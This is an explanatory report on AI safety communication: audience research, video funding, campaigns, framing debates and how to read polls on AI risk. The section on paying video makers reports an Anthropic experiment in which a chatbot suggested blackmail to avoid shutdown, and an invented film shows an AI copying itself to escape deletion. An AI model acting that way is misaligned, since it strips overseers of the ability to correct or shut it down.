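# Communicating AI Risk to the Public: What Communications Organisations Do and How to Tell Whether Their Messages Work

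## What AI safety communication tries to change

AI safety communication means explaining the dangers of artificial intelligence to people outside the field, usually in the hope that they will press governments or companies to reduce those dangers. Some organisations exist mainly to do this. They research audiences, train experts to speak to journalists, pay video makers and run advertising campaigns.

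The central worry of AI safety is losing control of AI. Companies are racing to build systems more capable than people, and Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody has a reliable way to make the goals of such systems fit with human ones. The most serious risk, called existential risk, is that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The field also overlaps with work on nearer harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or damage to children.

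For about a decade, people in AI safety spoke mostly to elites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and the people these donors funded went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

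The case for turning to the public as well rests on how elected politicians behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, argues that politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it, which in the United States favours a strong technology lobby. Some campaigners also argue that people have a right to a say. Devin Kim, president of the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, complained in October 2026 that AI development had so far had no meaningful democratic input. Not everyone welcomes the turn to the public. Merve Hickok, who heads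 a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to opposing camps has polarised the subject, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or reject it.

### The chain from exposure to policy

A message usually has to produce several other effects before it changes a law. Advertising theorists set out a sequence of such steps in the 1960s, called the hierarchy of effects, and specialists have recommended it for public health campaigns since the 1980s (Kite, Gale and colleagues, 2018, *From awareness to behaviour*). A version for AI risk has six steps.

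- Exposure: the message reaches a person. The video plays, or the article is open on the screen.
- Awareness: the person has heard of a risk or an argument, whether or not he or she accepts it.
- Concern: the person says, when asked, that the risk is worrying or likely.
- Salience: how high the issue ranks among the problems the person thinks most important.
- Action: the person signs a petition, contacts a representative or changes a vote. Getting people to do such things is mobilisation.
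- Policy: a government passes a law, signs a treaty or enforces a rule, or a company changes its practice.

Concern and salience are the pair people most often confuse. Someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them and say the same about forty other issues in the same interview. Salience is how important AI is to them compared with those other issues. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, identifies low salience as the present problem. It reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

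An invented campaign shows how a message can succeed at the early links and fail at later ones. A charity makes a two-minute film about an AI system that copies itself to avoid deletion, and pays for a million people in one country to see it. A month later, 300,000 of them remember the film and roughly what it was about, and half of those tell a pollster that they find the prospect worrying. When the pollster asks for the three most important problems facing the country, 3,000 of the 150,000 worried viewers name AI. The rest name prices, hospitals and immigration. Three hundred people sign the charity's petition, and no legislator changes a vote. The charity can truthfully report a million views or 150,000 worried viewers, and a donor would see either figure as success. But the campaign failed at salience and had little effect on the later links.

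Such losses are normal, and they compound from one stage to the next. In the psychologist William McGuire's account of persuasion, part of the audience drops out at each stage because people process messages so differently. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* summarises this account, which the planners of an American youth exercise campaign used. Out of a million viewers, 62,500 act if half of those remaining pass each of the four steps from exposure to action, but only 100 act if a tenth pass each step.

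A real public health campaign close to the invented one is Make Healthy Normal, a three-year television, billboard and social media campaign against obesity that the Australian state of New South Wales launched in 2015. An evaluation of its first phase found that people learned more about exercise guidelines and the dangers of excess weight but did not change their behaviour. Kite and colleagues then used surveys of the same population to test the chain. Of 1,225 people who answered the second survey, 35% recognised the adverts. People who had taken one step were generally more likely to have taken the next, from recognising the adverts through to trying to exercise more or eat less fast food. This gives some support for the order of the links, but someone already keen to get fit is more likely both to notice an advert about fitness and to go running, so the advert need not have caused the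 running.

Some marketers object that their colleagues rely on the chain because awareness is easy to count. Others point out that a campaign can work indirectly, for instance when news coverage of it pushes officials to act before most of the public has noticed. Kite, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Social Media Effects in Public Health Communication Campaigns*, report both objections and add a third, that on social media the steps can loop because a person who shares a message exposes others to it. The chain therefore works better as a checklist of what to measure than as a law about how minds change, though campaigners seldom complete the checklist. Of the 93 health campaigns in that review, 42 reported nothing beyond engagement (likes, shares and comments), and 55 collected no measure that could show whether the campaign had met its objective.

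People have already raised much the same doubt about AI campaigns. In November 2026 MIRI launched a film warning of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and planned cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. On LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, the pseudonymous commenter rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the film gives no reason why superintelligence would threaten everyone. Viewers, rcc wrote, would come away convinced only that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another commenter thought the film seemed fine, since plenty of people distrust AI companies anyway, but neither commenter offered data.

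### From open letters to campaigns

Two short texts from 2023 made AI risk a public subject. One was an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest released model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 31,000 people signed it. Its questions included whether to let machines spread propaganda, automate away all the jobs and risk losing control of civilisation.

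The other text was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to "open up discussion" and to show experts who took the danger seriously how many others did too. Most of its force came from its messengers, the people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads' signatures also raised suspicion. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also included the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In the chain, the statement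 was an attempt to raise awareness, and perhaps to make concern respectable. It contained no demand that an ordinary reader could act on.

*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) recalls that public talk of the end of the world then died down as people began to use AI for work, school and planning children's parties. AI safety organisations, however, did more to warn the public. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and communications over the technical research it was known for, and in 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Also in 2025, a second open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The letter drew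 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

By 2026 communication had become a line of work with its own funders and training. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online video makers, and sponsorship deals with well-known science channels. New groups appeared, including Evitable, a non-profit that wants to stop or slow AI progress and planned to begin the year by getting its message into the public conversation. In October, three years after its one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety backed a campaign in which video makers with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown.

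### What to say first

All this money and effort has intensified an old disagreement about whether messages should open with extinction or with the effects on jobs and children. The aspect of an issue that a message puts first is called its frame.

People who favour opening with extinction think only the full message can produce measures as drastic as the danger requires. They expect a politician who has heard only about milder problems to pass a milder law. Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that diluted messages also make listeners distrustful, because someone who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to propose annual reporting requirements.

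Advocates of opening with nearer harms believe that people act on what they can picture happening to themselves or their families. The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers that includes Trippenbach, argues that talk of extinction makes most people turn away. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who accepts that the catastrophic risk matters, adds that public concern about nearer harms can win rules that partly overlap with those needed for the larger danger, such as testing, incident reporting and independent oversight. The founder calls this overlap the least proven claim in the post.

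Some critics of extinction talk fall outside this second camp. AIwire (2023) reported that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the one-sentence statement a "wall of shame". It quoted her among experts who think such warnings are misguided because human-level AI is not the most pressing concern. The Seismic Foundation, by contrast, thinks extinction is a real danger but a poor topic to open with.

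Campaigners can raise both subjects at once, as the 2023 pause letter did. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* describes another example, a lawsuit that a coalition of advocacy groups filed in San Francisco in November 2026 to halt the development of new AI models. The complaint cites warnings of human extinction, while one of the groups behind it says chatbots have pushed children towards suicide. The two sides disagree about which subject to put first and how much to emphasise each. Research can answer only part of that question, because the two sides care about different links. An experiment that counts petition signatures gives direct evidence about mobilisation, but it cannot show whether a public roused by lost jobs will end up with laws strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

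### Why a study needs a comparison group

MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that it found the effects of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews hard to measure. The main difficulty is that opinion changes for many reasons at once. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then reported that they were more concerned. Part of that result may be what researchers call a demand effect, because people who have just read a page of warnings can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it out of politeness.

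Events between two surveys can also change viewers' opinions. Suppose the charity in the invented example surveys its viewers before the film and again a month later, and finds the share who worry about AI has risen from 50% to 58%. During that month a researcher may have quit an AI company with a public warning, as Jacob Coxon did on 8 September 2026 (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026), and worry will have risen among people who never saw the film.

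A comparison group deals with this. The charity puts the same questions, on the same dates, to similar people who did not see the film. If worry in that group rose from 50% to 55%, five of the eight points would have come without the film, which added the other three. This works only if the groups are alike, and people who choose to watch a film about AI differ from people who scroll past it. The most reliable solution is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who watches. Even then, some demand effect can survive, because only one group has seen the warning and can guess what the film-makers want.

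Few kinds of evidence about AI messages meet this standard, and several were never meant to. They answer other questions, some of them useful.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Polls, search data and news coverage | How many people have heard of AI risk, worry about it or rank it highly? | Cannot show which message, if any, caused a change |
| MaxDiff tests, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set | Which message do people prefer to the others? | People may prefer a message that does not change their minds |
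| Randomised experiments | Does a message change people's answers, compared with another message or none? | The setting is artificial, and the change may fade |
| Before-and-after studies | Did the same people answer differently after a talk, article or video? | No comparison group |
| Audience figures, such as viewer-minutes (one minute of a video watched by one person) | How many people watched, for how long and at what cost? | Silent on what viewers thought afterwards |
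| Polls around the warnings of September 2026 | How far does opinion move when a warning dominates the news? | Almost everyone heard the news, so few people are left to compare |
| Records of petitions, letters to representatives, votes and laws | Did people act, and did policy follow? | Laws have many causes besides public pressure |

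## What communications organisations do

Most organisations that do AI safety communications specialise in one or two kinds of work. Some study the public and test messages. Others coach researchers before interviews, help journalists find experts, pay video makers or publish their own videos. Campaign groups ask the public to act.

### Researching audiences and messages

Audience researchers use survey answers to advise on whom to address and what to tell them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers that prefers to start with nearer-term harms, does this for AI risk with methods from commercial marketing. These include segmentation, which divides a population into groups with similar attitudes so that a campaign can aim a different message at each, and testing messages against each other. In tests Seismic published in November 2025 with the agency Blue State and the Centre for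 Future Generations, messages about existential risk did worst.

Suppose a charity wants parents to support safety tests for chatbots. A researcher might advise it to focus on parents who already worry about social media, open with the story of a child harmed by a chatbot, and have a school nurse tell the story instead of a computer scientist. Without research, the charity would have to guess whom to address, what to say and who should say it.

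Surveys take weeks, but a small project called Safe to Say tries to keep pace with the news. According to the project's *Who builds this — and why*, each issue takes a current event in AI governance and lists what to say and what to avoid when talking to policymakers, the press and the public. The project checks its advice against simulated audiences. This can reveal a clumsy phrase overnight, but someone still has to find out whether real people react as the simulation predicts. The founders want to correct what they see as a large imbalance, and they estimate that the other side has 3,500 lobbyists and $175 million in political spending.

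### Helping researchers speak in public

Technical specialists may not know how to pitch an article to an opinion editor or answer a hostile question on television. In July 2025 Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, proposed that somebody start a consultancy to help them. The idea was one of ten on a personal list, which Hazell said did not represent the funder's policy.

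The firm would train researchers for interviews, help them write, pitch their op-eds to newspapers and plan their communications strategy. Hazell wanted at least one founder to have worked at a communications firm, because the work requires experience and contacts. Ordinary firms have both, but Hazell thought few consultants understood AI safety well enough. He also thought many research groups had no good reason to employ their own press officer. In its first months, the firm would ask potential clients what they needed, run or commission research on messages, frames and messengers, and learn who does what across the field.

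A reader who liked most of the list replied beneath it that this idea was weaker than the others. The reader doubted that many research groups would buy the service, since those doing technical work mostly want other researchers to take up their results. The reader also disliked the consultancy model, arguing that an organisation should employ its own staff for communication if it is central to the organisation's work, and perhaps ignore it otherwise. Founders who speak for themselves seemed more promising to the reader than hired advisers, as did people who make things for the public. The reader also thought big media launches were overrated, but admitted that this was a rule of thumb from technology start-ups that might not apply here.

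The most serious of these doubts is about demand, and BlueDot's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* gives evidence on both sides. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety and gives grants to people who make content about it. It reports that safety organisations want others to engage with their work, and that most have no staff who know how to achieve this. But communication is a low priority for them. They fear that an outsider who does not know the field will mishandle their research, and they are unwilling to spend time vetting and supervising one. They may therefore never hire a consultancy, even if it could help them a good deal.

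Donors can cover a communications organisation's fees when a client can't pay them. Good Impressions, which does marketing for AI safety organisations, has dedicated funding so that its fees do not prevent the projects it thinks matter most. BlueDot suggests that a studio set up to film events and turn research into videos could instead take on commercial clients and spend the profit on the AI safety content it most wanted to make, much as the software company AE Studios funds a research team from its client work.

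The advice to let founders speak for their organisations suits MIRI, whose leaders have long addressed the public themselves. It is of little use to a five-person laboratory whose founder freezes on camera.

### Working with journalists

When a story about AI breaks, a reporter on a deadline has only hours to find a qualified person who can explain it. Science media centres in several countries help by collecting short comments from experts and passing them to newsrooms. They also teach researchers how to deal with the press.

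New Zealand's Science Media Centre, which is funded by a government ministry, offers researchers support including full-length media workshops, a free monthly webinar and advice on writing a good quote. It has a policy on how it selects experts. The centre has covered AI risk as it would any other scientific story. For example, its *Frontier AI* lists expert reactions to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The centre published it on the first day of the summit and updated it after governments signed a joint declaration.

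Reporters find such a centre useful because they trust it not to favour one side. An AI safety group offering the same service would have a stake in which experts reporters called. Experts disagree widely on existential risk, so the choice of expert can determine how a story describes it. A group that wanted reporters' trust would need to publish its rules for choosing experts and sometimes recommend people who think the danger is exaggerated.

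The Tarbell Fellowship places journalists in major news organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is linked to the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, has helped pay for it. BlueDot hopes these journalists will cover AI safety with more nuance than outsiders could. The funder gives up control over the coverage, because an editor decides what the fellow covers and may want stories about school software or chip exports. In return, readers hear about AI from a newspaper they already trust, although some may trust it less once they learn who pays the reporter.

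### Paying video makers and making content

Several organisations now fund and train people who make online videos. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, opened a digital media accelerator in 2025. The accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and its application form listed planned spending of $100,000 a month. BlueDot gave creators more than $200,000 in six months and wanted to triple that by the end of the year. Technology donors had already spent much more than this on persuading elites.

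The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, recruits people who already have an audience. It gives them money, mentors and help with production, and in return 60% of what they post during the programme must concern AI's effects on society. About a dozen fellows finished in spring 2026, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about books. Another, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora. She mostly covers AI through its effects on work, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her viewers might not otherwise hear from AI safety people.

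BlueDot also prefers to teach AI safety to people who already film and edit well, rather than train people who know AI safety to make films. Much of the teaching is about vocabulary. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade Research, told the fellows that terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He had learned to talk about extinction by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more. These people were willing to chat with a stranger, so the method may work less well on others.

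BlueDot considers content good if it is engaging and makes a complex topic accessible without misleading or overhyping it. These aims can conflict. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", drawing on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but it led with the most lurid finding, and funders who judge videos by views will reward other creators for doing the same.

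An organisation can also pay for a single video on somebody else's channel. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. Views are a crude measure, and some funders compare cost per viewer-minute instead, but the gap is wide enough to explain why small organisations pay to reach other channels' audiences.

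Channel owners keep their own opinions. Hank Green, SciShow's host, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he added that he was an optimist and took the other views seriously. A sponsor may find that awkward, but a host who doubts the conclusion and still thinks the subject deserves an episode may convince doubtful viewers more than a campaigner would.

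Some organisations make their own material. 80,000 Hours produces podcasts, articles and YouTube videos, and CivAI builds live demonstrations of what AI can do. Organisations that make content in-house have full control over its accuracy and tone, but they have to pay salaries before they know whether it will attract an audience.

The AI Risk Network, run by the former investigative journalist John Sherman, makes podcasts and videos about the risk of human extinction from AI, including a show for parents and one in which comedians discuss the danger. Its appeal for donations, *Amplifying AI Extinction Risk Awareness Before It's Too Late*, names six staff and puts costs at about $50,000 a month, including salaries and advertising. The network had received just under $199,000, enough for about four months. About four-fifths of that came from the Center for AI Safety, so losing this one donor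 would have threatened the whole operation. A reader of the appeal asked why videos with so many views had so few likes, and whether the network had bought the views. A staff member answered that such ratios vary widely and that the network had recently prioritised reach.

Creators who work alone are in an even weaker position. BlueDot sees no clear way to make a living from AI safety content, and says creators spend much of their time keeping their projects going. Most of the projects it wants to see would take some of that work off them. An agency could find sponsors and editors and handle contracts. Shared studios would let creators borrow equipment and meet others doing similar work. A live database could hold quotations, clips and ideas from experts, so that video makers do not each have to work out which parts of the subject are important. BlueDot also wants short competitions where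 people can try making AI safety content, a programme that pairs creators with mentors, and grants that support excellent creators for years instead of months.

### Running public campaigns

Campaign groups start with a demand and try to get people to sign petitions, call politicians or protest. They need allies, who often have different reasons for joining. In early 2026 a declaration of AI policy priorities, including "Keeping Humans In Charge", won endorsements from the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. A coalition this wide can show politicians that the issue crosses party lines, though its members may disagree once somebody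 drafts a law.

Other groups protest. PauseAI US has demonstrated on Capitol Hill. Stop AI, a separate group, has repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. It is not a formal non-profit and has none of the large donors who support much of the field.

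The protest groups have also had to respond to violence and threats by individuals. In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders. It said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and it warned the police and AI companies about him. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member of either group, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported.

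Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who attributed the attack on Altman's home to incendiary talk from "doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticised such talk, argues in Techdirt that telling people they are about to die can radicalise those who are already vulnerable. Two cases are not enough to show how often this happens, or whether either man would have behaved differently without the warnings. Campaigners still have to consider this risk, because a message that reaches millions of people will reach a few who are unstable.

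### The proposal for an AI version of Climate Outreach

In 2026 a communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work reviewed AI risk communication and found that every kind of work was being done somewhere, but no organisation brought it together. The specialist proposed Climate Outreach, a British climate charity, as a model.

Climate Outreach's best-known project, Britain Talks Climate, divides the British public into seven groups by the values behind their worldview, rather than by age or income. The original study surveyed 10,385 people. For each group, the charity works out which messages move its members and whom they trust to deliver them. It gives the results away as a toolkit, with training, and avoids siding with any political party. Users range from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses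 climate science. This uptake is good evidence that communicators want the toolkit. Whether the toolkit changes listeners' minds is harder to establish, though the specialist takes the uptake as proof that the model works.

The specialist found that AI safety lacked training for trusted messengers who are not AI experts, such as doctors, clergy and other professionals. These messengers would speak to sceptical adults who never look for information about AI. The Frame Fellowship comes close, since Oganah and most of the other fellows were new to AI safety. But people choose which video makers to follow, and online platforms mostly show them more of what they already like, whereas a doctor or a priest meets people who did not choose to hear about AI.

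The specialist first wanted a new survey as large as the climate one, then noticed that much of the information already existed. In November 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom about eight uses of AI. A new body could build on those answers, ask Climate Outreach's seven existing groups a few questions about AI, find out whom each group trusts, and test different frames on them. This would cost much less than starting again if the two institutes agreed to cooperate, but the specialist had not yet asked them.

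People who replied were interested but raised doubts. One did not think a lack of public engagement was holding AI safety back, and said people already hear so many stories about AI that they no longer know whom to believe. The specialist answered that governments respond to issues the public ranks as important and that time to act was running short. Another reader suggested that the organisation might do more good by helping people who work on policy, and then professional groups, than by addressing the general public. The specialist agreed to test this first.

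The second reader also wondered whether the argument relied too heavily on the comparison with climate, since an AI body would need different audiences, neutrality and legitimacy. Neutrality looks like the hardest of these to achieve. Climate Outreach can stay out of party politics and rely on a scientific consensus about climate change, but researchers have no such consensus about extinction from AI. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, while other prominent researchers were warning of such danger. A body that trained doctors to talk about AI would have to decide what they should say about extinction, and either answer would look partisan to somebody. It could begin with nearer harms, which fewer people dispute, but that would mean taking a side in the argument about which harms to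 discuss first.

The specialist expected that even a successful project would shift opinion in its target groups by only a few percentage points to a little over ten.

### Choosing a public messenger: the case of John Sherman

An organisation that hires a spokesperson also becomes associated with that person's past statements. The Center for AI Safety learned this in 2025, after making John Sherman, who later ran the AI Risk Network, its director of public engagement and national spokesperson that spring.

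On paper he was an obvious choice. He had won a Peabody Award, one of American broadcasting's main honours, and had worked in journalism and advertising. He became alarmed about AI in 2023 and started a podcast, *For Humanity*, which gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. The centre wanted families to talk about AI risk at home, and planned to have him handle video advertisements, new podcasts, deals with influencers and work with community groups.

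The Center for AI Safety knew that John Sherman would speak forcefully. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, quotes him describing extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered" and saying that it was "time to get loud".

Sherman probably held the post for two months or less. Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube show *Doom Debates*, made public that the centre had dismissed him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the danger was. Sherman's podcast still gave his title at the centre on 12 May 2025, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*. By July, when he was recruiting a presenter for a new show, The AI Risk Network's *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode* called him president of that network and did not mention the centre.

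People in AI safety disagreed about the dismissal. Some thought the centre had given in to a pressure campaign and put its reputation before the truth. They pointed out that Sherman had predicted what others would do and had not called for violence. Others replied that a spokesperson addresses everybody listening, including unstable people who may take a prediction as permission. One person thought somebody ought to say such things, but perhaps not an employee of a group that needs allies to get laws passed.

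It is harder to answer the complaint that the centre should not have hired Sherman if it could not accept remarks of this kind, because he had been making his views public for more than a year. In October 2024 he released an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI" with the founder of Stop AI whom that group later expelled. In December he released a documentary about the group, which about 60,000 people watched. The centre could have got a fair idea of the risk by spending a few days reviewing his earlier programmes. Techdirt reported that after the founder disappeared in November 2025, Sherman publicly begged him not to do anything violent and took both programmes down.

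The centre later chose a very different person for similar work, appointing Rochelle Nadhiri as head of public engagement on 8 June 2026. She had run communications at Robinhood, a share-trading company, and had previously worked at Meta. In the Center for AI Safety (2026) announcement, she described AI safety as a concrete challenge for institutions and policy decisions and did not mention extinction. Her job includes media relations and what the centre calls narrative strategy, and covers policymakers and journalists as well as the general public. The centre still supported more outspoken people. In October it backed the video makers' campaign for a global slowdown, whose hosts have their own audiences and can say things that would be awkward coming from the centre's staff.

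## Measuring awareness with polls, search data and news coverage

To judge public awareness, a communications organisation needs figures for the whole population, collected repeatedly to show changes. It can't rely on data from its own followers, because they chose to follow it. Pollsters supply most of the population figures. Search records and counts of news stories are cheap and show daily what has caught people's attention, but they don't measure what people think.

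Awareness of AI in general is already so high that a campaign could hardly raise it. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found in December 2025 that 96% of American adults had heard of AI and 90% knew of tools such as ChatGPT. Asking how much people have heard leaves more room to measure change. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76% of Americans surveyed in June and July 2026 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but only 23% had heard "a great deal". Awareness also varies widely between countries. In an international Pew Research Center survey reported by Futurism, roughly half of adults in wealthier countries such as Japan and Germany had heard "a lot" about AI, against 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

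These questions are about AI in general, and a person may have heard a lot about chatbots without hearing the idea that AI could cause human extinction. To measure awareness of that idea, pollsters have to ask about it specifically. The large repeated polls mostly cover how worried or hopeful people are, so they track concern rather than awareness.

People's reports of their own awareness are also unreliable. The Annenberg centre asked 1,240 people its "how much have you heard" question twice, about four months apart. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order both times. Some people had heard more in the meantime, but others probably changed their answer without having heard any more.

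### How large a change has to be

Pollsters question a thousand or so people to learn about millions, and by bad luck the thousand may include too many worriers. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who give a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which describes how far a sample's result typically is from the true figure. Multiplying by 1.96 widens the range so that it would contain the true figure in 95 samples out of 100.

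If half of 1,000 poll respondents say AI worries them, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%. The margin is widest when 50% give a particular answer and shrinks to about 2 points when only 10% do. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

Few real polls use a simple random sample. If too few young men answer, the pollster gives more weight to each one who did, and this weighting makes the result less precise. Pollsters express the loss of precision as a design effect. The Annenberg centre's summer survey had 1,320 respondents, which would give a margin of error of 2.7 points for a simple random sample. Its design effect was 1.67, and multiplying by the square root of 1.67 raises the margin to 3.5 points. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790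 people.

The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger than for either poll alone, because one poll may have come out too low and the other too high. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For two polls of 1,000 people each, that is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. If the share of people who are worried rises from 50% to 53%, chance could easily account for the whole rise.

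Published margins are not always comparable either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a margin of 2.5 points for 1,562 adults, which matches the formula without a design effect. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 3.3 points for 1,397 adults, with the design effect included. Most of the apparent loss of precision comes from this change in reporting. If the design effect was similar in both years, a change between the two polls must exceed about 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

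A pollster can reduce the margin of error on a change in opinion by interviewing the same people again, because differences between individuals then cancel out. The Annenberg centre did this with 1,241 of its respondents in 2026. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples, with a plausible range of 6.9 to 16.6. Among the people interviewed both times, it rose by 12.5 points, with a narrower range of 9.0 to 16.1. However, repeated interviews about AI may make panel members pay more attention to it than other people do.

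### Wording, answer options and samples

The formula covers only error due to chance. Gallup (2026) warns in the notes to its own polls that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce other errors. These can be much larger than 3 points.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) shows how much question wording matters within one pollster's data. When Civiqs asked Americans whether AI was generally a good or a bad thing, "bad" led by 44% to 35%. When it asked about AI's impact on the world, "negative" led by 49% to 18%, so a campaigner could quote a gap of either 9 or 31 points.

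A small change in a poll question's wording can also create a false trend. In April 2025 Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on "medical advances", and 59% expected more good than harm. In March 2026 it asked about "health care" instead, and only 43% expected more good than harm. The drop may come from the new wording rather than a loss of confidence, since people may like the idea of AI discovering drugs but dislike the idea of it handling their appointments. Quinnipiac rightly leaves the two results out of its table of trends.

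Answer options matter as much. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 Americans to rate AI's risk to society on a five-point scale. While 48.6% chose one of the top two points, about 86% chose one of those or the middle point, "somewhat risky". Either number could appear in a headline as the share who think AI is risky. When they rated the risk to themselves, only 24.1% chose one of the top two points.

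Poll results also change when people can express mixed feelings. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked only about concern, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports responses to a June question that asked people to weigh concern against excitement and let them choose "equally". It found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% felt both equally. The results are compatible because someone who feels both equally can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that AI concerns them.

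Poll results also depend on how the pollster finds respondents. In a probability sample, every adult has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac gets close to this by dialling random telephone numbers, and the Annenberg centre does so by recruiting a standing panel at random. Many cheaper polls use volunteers who have signed up to take surveys online. Weighting can correct a volunteer sample that is too young or too educated, but it cannot easily correct one that is unusually interested in computers. The sampling formula also does not strictly apply to volunteer samples. The mode of interview affects answers too, because people may be less willing to admit ignorance to a live interviewer than on a web page.

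For these reasons, two competent surveys can give very different results for the same country. In December 2025 a majority of respondents to the South Carolina tracker, an online survey, thought AI's effect on society was positive. Two to three months later, only 17% of the Annenberg centre's panel expected a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years. Opinion cannot have fallen that far in one winter. The questions covered different periods, and a third of the Annenberg respondents chose a middle option. Survey results can be safely compared only when the question, the answer options and the type of sample are the same.

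### The trend up to August 2026

Pew's series is the longest. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came as ChatGPT spread and the first open letters about extinction appeared, and a yearly poll cannot separate their effects. Even if the letters contributed, the share did not visibly rise during the three years of campaigning that followed.

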